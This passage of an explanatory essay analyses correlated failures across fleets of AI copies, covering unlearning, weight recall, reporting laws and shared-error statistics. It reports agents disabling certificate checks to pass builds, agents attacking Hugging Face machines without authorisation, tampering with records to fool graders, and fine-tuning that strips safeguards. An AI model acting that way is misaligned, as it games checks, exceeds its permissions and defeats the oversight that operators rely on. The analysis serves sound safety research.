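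Researchers can fine-tune the model again to check whether the information behind a removed ability is still there. If the model recovers the ability after a few steps, much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, most of the information was probably still there.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that fine-tuning designed to undo the leading methods has consistently succeeded within dozens of steps. Developers often report that their defences can withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers try to break them, even the most resistant last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

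Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. These results suggest that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge, although they don't rule out that it sometimes removes some.

Keeping the material out of the original training data works better for some purposes. Studies from 2025 found that models were more resistant to later tampering when developers had filtered out whole scientific or technical fields. One filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering was less effective at preventing simpler tendencies, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. It also didn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its context. A model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook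 or paper.

Neither approach would suit the installer workaround well, because it depends on an ordinary fact about software and a tendency to use that fact when a build fails. Even if unlearning removed the fact from the weights, a single entry in a shared store could supply it again.

Suppression may still be enough for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because users can't retrain it to recover what was suppressed. The protection is weaker if customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even well-intentioned fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had seemed relatively safe. Products that learn from everyday use also train continually. Ordinary updates are probably less efficient at undoing suppression than a deliberate attack, but if the reward still favours builds that pass with the checks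 off, each update could strengthen the old habit. Before relying on unlearning, the developer would have to correct the reward, as Cursor did when it started to count Composer's broken tool calls as failures.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model or publish a better version, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing copies they already have. The number of downloads doesn't show how many copies are in use, since one person may download the model many times and one download can supply many machines.

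People who have the weights can also switch off any separate safety filters and fine-tune the model to ignore its training. People have published thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. A recall would have to reach these too, even when they have new names and their makers have no contact with the original developer.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* traces the problem to scientific publishing. AI researchers routinely shared their models so that others could check and build on the work, which also made the models easy to copy and modify. Shevlane studied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, in which the company published increasingly capable versions over time. Staging gives a developer time to look for problems and cancel the next release, but the developer can't take back versions that are already public.

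Developers can keep some ability to recall a model if they don't release all of it. For example, a developer could let users run most of a model on their own machines but keep a few layers on its own servers, then switch those layers off if it later found a serious fault. But tests on small models suggest that attackers can reconstruct small missing parts. The model also runs more slowly because it has to communicate with the server for every token.

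Another proposal is to lock a model to approved chips, but this would require specialised hardware. Encrypting the model so that it can run only with the developer's help is practical for networks with tens of millions of weights, which are tiny by current standards. Casper and colleagues don't count any of these arrangements as an open-weight release in the usual sense. Marks hidden in the weights could help researchers identify copies of a model, but wouldn't enable anyone to delete them.

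### Recall powers and reporting deadlines

European law lets regulators seek the recall of a model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines recall of an AI system as a measure aimed at returning it to the provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. Withdrawal is narrower and means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A company could therefore withdraw a model by ending new sales, while a recall would also cover copies its customers already had.

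Those definitions refer to AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 93* applies the terms to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The Commission's AI Office may first discuss the problem with the provider. If a provider whose model poses systemic risk offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The article sets no time limit for these steps.

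The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes delay obligations for many high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028 and expand the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Article 93, but a legal power to recall a model doesn't make recall technically possible. Even if the Commission asked a developer to stop distributing open weights, the developer couldn't disable copies on other people's computers.

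California and New York have passed laws that set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. Both laws are aimed at very serious incidents, so developers probably wouldn't have to report a sycophantic update or an agent's habit of skipping certificate checks.

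The exposure formula lets us compare these deadlines with the speed of actual events. The last column below assumes the same fleet of 100,000 copies, each taking 20 actions an hour.

| Interval | Hours | Actions the fleet would take |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's file available for download | 1.3 | 2.6 million |
| One Cursor update cycle | 5 | 10 million |
| OpenAI agents spreading through Hugging Face's machines | Under 13 | Up to 26 million |
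| The GPT-4o rollback, once begun | 24 | 48 million |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 | 144 million |
| California's standard reporting deadline | 360 | 720 million |

A company that released checkpoints as often as Cursor could release 14 in 72 hours and 72 in 15 days. By the time a regulator received a report on the last permitted day, the version involved might no longer exist. A harmful trick can spread through messages much faster than new checkpoints are released. On the German wiki, one agent posted a technique and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

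These deadlines apply only to telling the government, so a developer can meet them while leaving a faulty system running. The time allowed also depends on when the developer recognises the incident. In OpenAI's case, agents left each other notes for weeks before the company's incident leaders understood what was happening.

Reports can still help other developers look for the same fault and let regulators check a repair afterwards, as NHTSA is doing with Waymo and school buses. Limiting exposure in the first few hours depends on the developer's own monitoring and on whether the staff on duty have authority to stop the system.

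### The case for central updates

Despite these difficulties, a fleet of AI copies can be much easier to correct than a large group of people. If a taxi company learned that its human drivers were going too fast on flooded roads, it could warn them and arrange training, but some would miss the message, and others would forget it or trust their own judgement. Waymo changed the operating rules for all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the incident. It owned every car, so it didn't have to notify other owners.

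Corrections to an AI system can also last, while advice to people often doesn't. Once a developer has a working fix, it can include the fix in every later version, so new copies have it from the start. The developer can test the exact checkpoint it plans to release on thousands of difficult cases and restore the old version if the new one is worse, whereas nobody can return a person to how they were before they picked up a bad habit. Rare mistakes also show up sooner in a large fleet, so the developer may have enough examples to find a cause that a single driver's employer would take years to notice.

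The main objection is that the channel that delivers fixes also delivers faults. Waymo's cars started passing stopped school buses because of a software release, and CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with an automatic update. A mistaken correction can also reach every copy, whereas some people given bad advice would probably ignore it.

Central updating has the clearest advantage when the developer controls all the copies and can restrict what they do while it looks for the cause of a problem. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways for weeks without knowing how to make them recognise a closed lane. The advantage is smaller when only a new checkpoint will help, because the developer has to find the fault, fix it and show that the fix works. If the weights are published, the developer can release a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

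## How the risks compare with those of individual people

If a company gives the work of 1,000 employees to 1,000 copies of one AI model, its risk can change a great deal, even if each copy makes serious mistakes exactly as often as an employee does. Employees mostly make mistakes at different times and for different reasons, while copies with the same weights may all make the same mistake on the same day. The risk also depends on how fast each group shares what it learns, how much it costs to add members, and what the company achieves by removing or punishing one member.

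### The same average, a different worst day

Let N copies each have probability p of failing on some occasion, such as the day a new kind of malicious email arrives. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how far two copies tend to fail together. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np, and the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

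Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The formula for the variance is the sum of p(1 − p) for each of the N copies and ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different copies.

With N = 1,000 copies, each with a probability p = 0.001 of failing, the average is one failure per occasion whatever the correlation ρ between failures. If ρ = 0, the variance is also about 1, and most occasions have zero, one or two failures. If ρ = 1, the variance is 999, because all the copies fail together on one occasion in 1,000 and none fail on the others.

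Results for values in between depend on how the correlation arises. The table is based on the assumption that all the copies do the same thing on a share ρ of occasions and act independently on the rest.

| ρ | Average failures | Standard deviation | At least one copy fails | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 63% of occasions | Practically never |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 57% | 1 in 10,000 |
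| 0.5 | 1 | 22 | 32% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Whether uniform copies are riskier than a varied workforce depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. If an attacker needs to fool only one employee to get into a network, the varied workforce is the weaker defence, because somebody will usually fall for the trick. Uniform copies are more dangerous when the harm comes from many failures at once, such as when every agent that could do the work stops together.

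A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability when a fleet is uniform. Suppose 1,000 copies get through 100 occasions without a failure. If the copies fail independently, the record covers 100,000 trials, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would almost certainly have produced at least one failure. If they always fail together, the record covers only 100 independent trials, and the same failure rate would produce a clean record 90% of the time. In general, N copies provide about as much evidence as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent copies, where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. At ρ = 0.1, 1,000 copies provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

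### What correlation does to a two-person rule

Banks, laboratories and armed forces often require two people to approve a dangerous action. If each person approves one in every 1,000 bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve one in a million. If their mistakes are perfectly correlated, both will approve one in 1,000, and the second approval adds no protection.

The general formula appears in a study of AI models that check each other's work, by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If the two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

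p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

When mistakes are rare, nearly all the risk of joint failure comes from correlation. With both error rates at 0.001, even ρ = 0.01 raises joint failures from the independent rate of 1 in a million to 11 in a million, and ρ = 0.3 raises them to 300 in a million.

This could matter with the installer workaround. Many companies have one agent write a change and another review it. If both run on a model that has learned to turn off certificate checks, the reviewer may not flag a change that does so.

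### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using a reviewer from another developer is an obvious remedy, but its errors may still overlap with those of the model it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards: HELM, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and one run by Hugging Face, with answers from 349 models to 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

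On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement between two models by about 2 percentage points, while making either model more accurate by one standard deviation raised it by more than 5. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong answers that are tempting to anyone, including people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests the same explanation for its finding that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In that benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

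These agreement rates are not values of ρ, because they count only questions that both models had already got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ itself. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula for independent copies then gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2,

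so the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. But all nine judges got the same new wording each time, so these results don't show what happens when each judge has a different prompt.

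Pairwise correlations can also hide the worst case, in which all the checkers are wrong at once. Suppose three checkers are each wrong half the time, and any two of them have uncorrelated errors. Two different patterns fit this description. All three could be wrong on a quarter of questions and exactly one on the rest. Or exactly two could be wrong on three-quarters of questions and none on the rest, in which case the three never all fail together.

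Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that all the models fail on some problems for a shared reason that pairwise comparisons don't capture.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. They compared pairs of models drawn from 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations and judged whether a claim was true. The correlation between paired models fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. They conclude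 that a buyer should care more about a checker's accuracy than its family.

That advice fits checkers that are often wrong, but it may not fit rare disasters. If both checkers have an error rate of 25%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint failures by about 14%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same change cuts them by 28%, because correlation then accounts for almost all joint failures. This assumes that rare, serious failures are as correlated as ordinary ones, which these experiments didn't test.

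### Copies of one model with different prompts

Two copies of one model should make more similar mistakes than two different models would. Their mistakes can still differ, because the copies have different contexts and models usually choose among likely next words with some randomness.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the effect of randomness alone by running the same agent 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that involves web searches and other tools. The intraclass correlation they report is in effect the value of ρ between two runs on the same question. Across difficulty levels, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and from 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5. The stronger model was more consistent at every level, so ρ may rise as models improve. Part of this correlation exists because some questions are harder than others, which would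 make people's mistakes coincide too.

Giving each copy different instructions can lower ρ, though not reliably. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether evidence supported a claim. One had instructions to be sceptical, one to defend the claim and one to check the details as an expert in the subject.

| Pair of roles | Lowest ρ on six datasets | Highest ρ |
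|---|---|---|
| Sceptic and defender | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Sceptic and expert | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Defender and expert | 0.67 | 0.93 |

If two such judges are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong on 4% of claims when their errors are independent, 8.6% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.29, and 18.9% when it is 0.93. The copies also read each other's first arguments before giving their final verdicts, so some of the correlation may come from the discussion rather than the shared weights. Rewriting the role prompts did not remove all the errors. On a separate set of 120 claims, the panel got 49 wrong with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives.

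Ji's results suggest that if a company tells one reviewer to check agents' changes specifically for weakened security, it should let that reviewer block a change alone. In the panel, two votes for a claim decided the outcome before the sceptic could veto it, so the two most similar judges could outvote the most independent one.

Giving copies different evidence probably helps more than giving them different roles. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a model repeatedly extract information from invented documents, and the errors in readings of the same document had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula above, 32 such readings are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. When a program combined 32 readings of one document as if they were independent, the ranges it gave contained the true value only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a single reading. This overconfidence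 disappeared when the readings came from 16 separate documents.

Personas are a weaker way to vary a fleet. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents' outputs overlapped less when their personas were more varied, but that the overlap grew as agents were added. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), training a model specifically to play personas made the simulated population less varied.

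Companies can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues have both checkers judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases in which both consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it would not catch a reviewer that consistently judged the installer setting safe. In one set of tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and the check could prove only 11%.

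### When everyone relies on the same system

Shared mistakes can do harm even when the shared system is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

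An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two firms hire in turn from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own interviewers identify the outstanding candidate half the time and otherwise rank everyone at random. The algorithm identifies that candidate 65% of the time and otherwise also ranks everyone at random. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 88% of the time. If both rely on their own interviewers, the figure is 92%, because the second firm makes its own assessment and may spot the outstanding candidate if the first firm did not.

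Each firm would still choose the algorithm. If its rival uses interviewers, switching to the algorithm raises its chance of getting the outstanding candidate from 46% to 52%. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 42% to 44%. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 44% chance instead of the 46% it would have had if neither had switched.

The loss is small in this example, and a later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), suggests that it may often be limited. The paper derives a bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Individual applicants can still fare badly. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with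 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of exclusion by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, 1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both if the errors were independent. If the actual share is 4%, the score is 4, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.33.

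In the experiments, systems that shared training data reliably produced more similar outcomes. Systems built from a shared model gave mixed results, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task. Training only a small final layer made outcomes more alike than retraining all the weights did. Customised versions of one model may therefore differ enough to reduce correlated failures, but a company would need to measure this for the method it uses.

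### Copies as insiders and attackers

Security teams have long planned for dishonest employees and criminal groups. Copies of a model differ from both in several ways.

| | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from one another | Through speech, at about 39 bits a second, and through reading and practice | Through notes, within seconds; through new weights, within hours or months |
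| Similarity of disposition | Varied, with some shared habits | Nearly the same, except where contexts differ |
| Cost of adding another | Recruitment and training, often for months | Computing time, if the hardware is available |
| Removing one | Loses what that person never wrote down | Loses only what the copy never saved |
| Deterrence | Dismissal, prosecution and loss of reputation | Mostly changes to training and access |

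After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI warned organisations to stop assuming that skilled attacks need continuous human direction or are subject to the "attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers". It called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and said it expects criminals to use such groups deliberately. It added that the usual defences, such as giving each account as little access as possible, remain vital.

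Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more alarmed. In *Why Hugging Face worries me*, he argues that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster, and he is especially troubled that some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation, as saying the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though this is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

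The evidence supports Clark on speed more clearly than on the quality of coordination. The agents shared discoveries within hours, but much of their effort went into a check that wasn't running. An agent that sacrifices its run gives up much less than a person who risks prison, so "selflessness" may exaggerate what happened.

Similar dispositions could nevertheless remove one of the main protections against human conspiracies, that someone may report them. If each member of a group independently has a 5% chance of reporting a theft, the chance that nobody reports it is 36% for a group of 20 and 0.6% for a group of 100. If the members are copies that always make the same choice, that chance stays at 95% whatever the group's size. In July, none of the few agents that considered alerting a person did so. A developer could reverse this effect by training the model to report misconduct, since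 every copy would then be more likely to report it.

Running many copies also gives an attacker only limited variety. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a company's defences. If 300 copies search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. If they all follow the same line of thought in half of attacks, the overall chance falls to 48%. An attacker can recover some of the loss by giving the copies different instructions or different parts of the system to search, and a shared message board helps them avoid repeating each other's work.

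Removing a key person often sets a criminal group back, because others can't easily replace that person's skills and contacts. Stopping a copy does less damage to a group of agents if its findings are in a shared store, as OpenAI found when later agents reused files that earlier ones had left. Shared records also make ordinary work more reliable. A company can be unable to maintain its own software after an employee resigns, but it can easily replace an agent whose work is well documented.

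Deterrence works poorly on an agent that won't exist after its task ends. Immediate consequences do seem to matter, though, since the July agents made less use of tricks that could end their own runs. OpenAI also found that the agents tampered with records to fool the automatic graders, but found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. This suggests that they were mainly trying to raise their scores.

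Penalising the behaviour in training is therefore the closest equivalent to a deterrent. It changes every copy, whereas punishing one employee only warns the others. But if the developer penalises only the misconduct it detects, it may teach the copies to hide the rest. OpenAI says the tampering it observed never altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. Keeping such records where agents cannot alter them matters more when punishment does little to deter them.

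### Whether to make the fleet more varied

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few expensive models will probably power most agents, so the agents would share weaknesses, biases and security holes. The report recommends using a wider range of models, watching for agents that behave alike, and releasing updates gradually.

The case for uniformity is that a developer can test one checkpoint and fix every copy at once, whereas an employer can't learn how all accountants will behave by testing one.

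That argument is strong for faults that tests can reveal. But attackers with access to the same model can also test it, revising a malicious message in private until it works and then sending it to every copy. They learn more about the other copies this way than a swindler learns about other bank clerks by practising on one.

Using several different models also has drawbacks. Suppose a company divides its agents equally among five models, each with a 1% chance of being vulnerable to a new attack. If these weaknesses are independent, the chance that at least one model is vulnerable rises from 1% to 4.9%, but a successful attack would usually reach only a fifth of the agents. The company would also have to test and repair five models, and the studies of correlated error suggest that their weaknesses would not be fully independent.

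Varying the checks therefore makes more sense than varying every worker. OpenAI recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. Three controls that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in a million if they were independent. If two of them ran on the same model and their misses had a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the three would together miss about one in 33,000. Replacing one of those two with an ordinary program that blocks changes to the installer's security settings would avoid relying on the same model's judgement twice.

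### Human organisations also share habits

Employees aren't fully independent either. They follow the same manuals, attend the same training and pick up bad habits from colleagues. Bara gives the example of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. Each makes a different argument, but all three relied on the same credit-rating report, so their agreement is little more evidence than one analyst's opinion would be.

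Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about hiring managers, whose shared social prejudices may lead them to reject the same people. But they cite research showing that these prejudices vary between employers, with 21% of firms responsible for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may therefore get fair treatment from another.

In a rough comparison using Kohli's data, simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. That implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI models on the same tasks. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A misconception that most people shared would have counted as correct, and a model that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

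Copies can also garble what they pass on, much as people do. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now old, but the result is a reason to have copies read the original note rather than a chain of summaries.

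A fleet of copies is more like a large organisation with one very detailed manual than like a thousand unrelated people. But where the manual doesn't cover a situation, employees fall back on their own experience, whereas copies all fall back on the same weights. An employee who has worked elsewhere may recognise that turning off certificate checks is dangerous, while another copy of the agent has no outside experience unless somebody puts it in the context.

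None of these studies compares people with copies of one model on rare, seriously harmful actions. They mostly use exam questions and judgements about text, where mistakes are common. A more useful test would send the same series of deceptive requests to several hundred employees and several hundred agents in realistic jobs, then count how often each group failed and how many failed on the same request.
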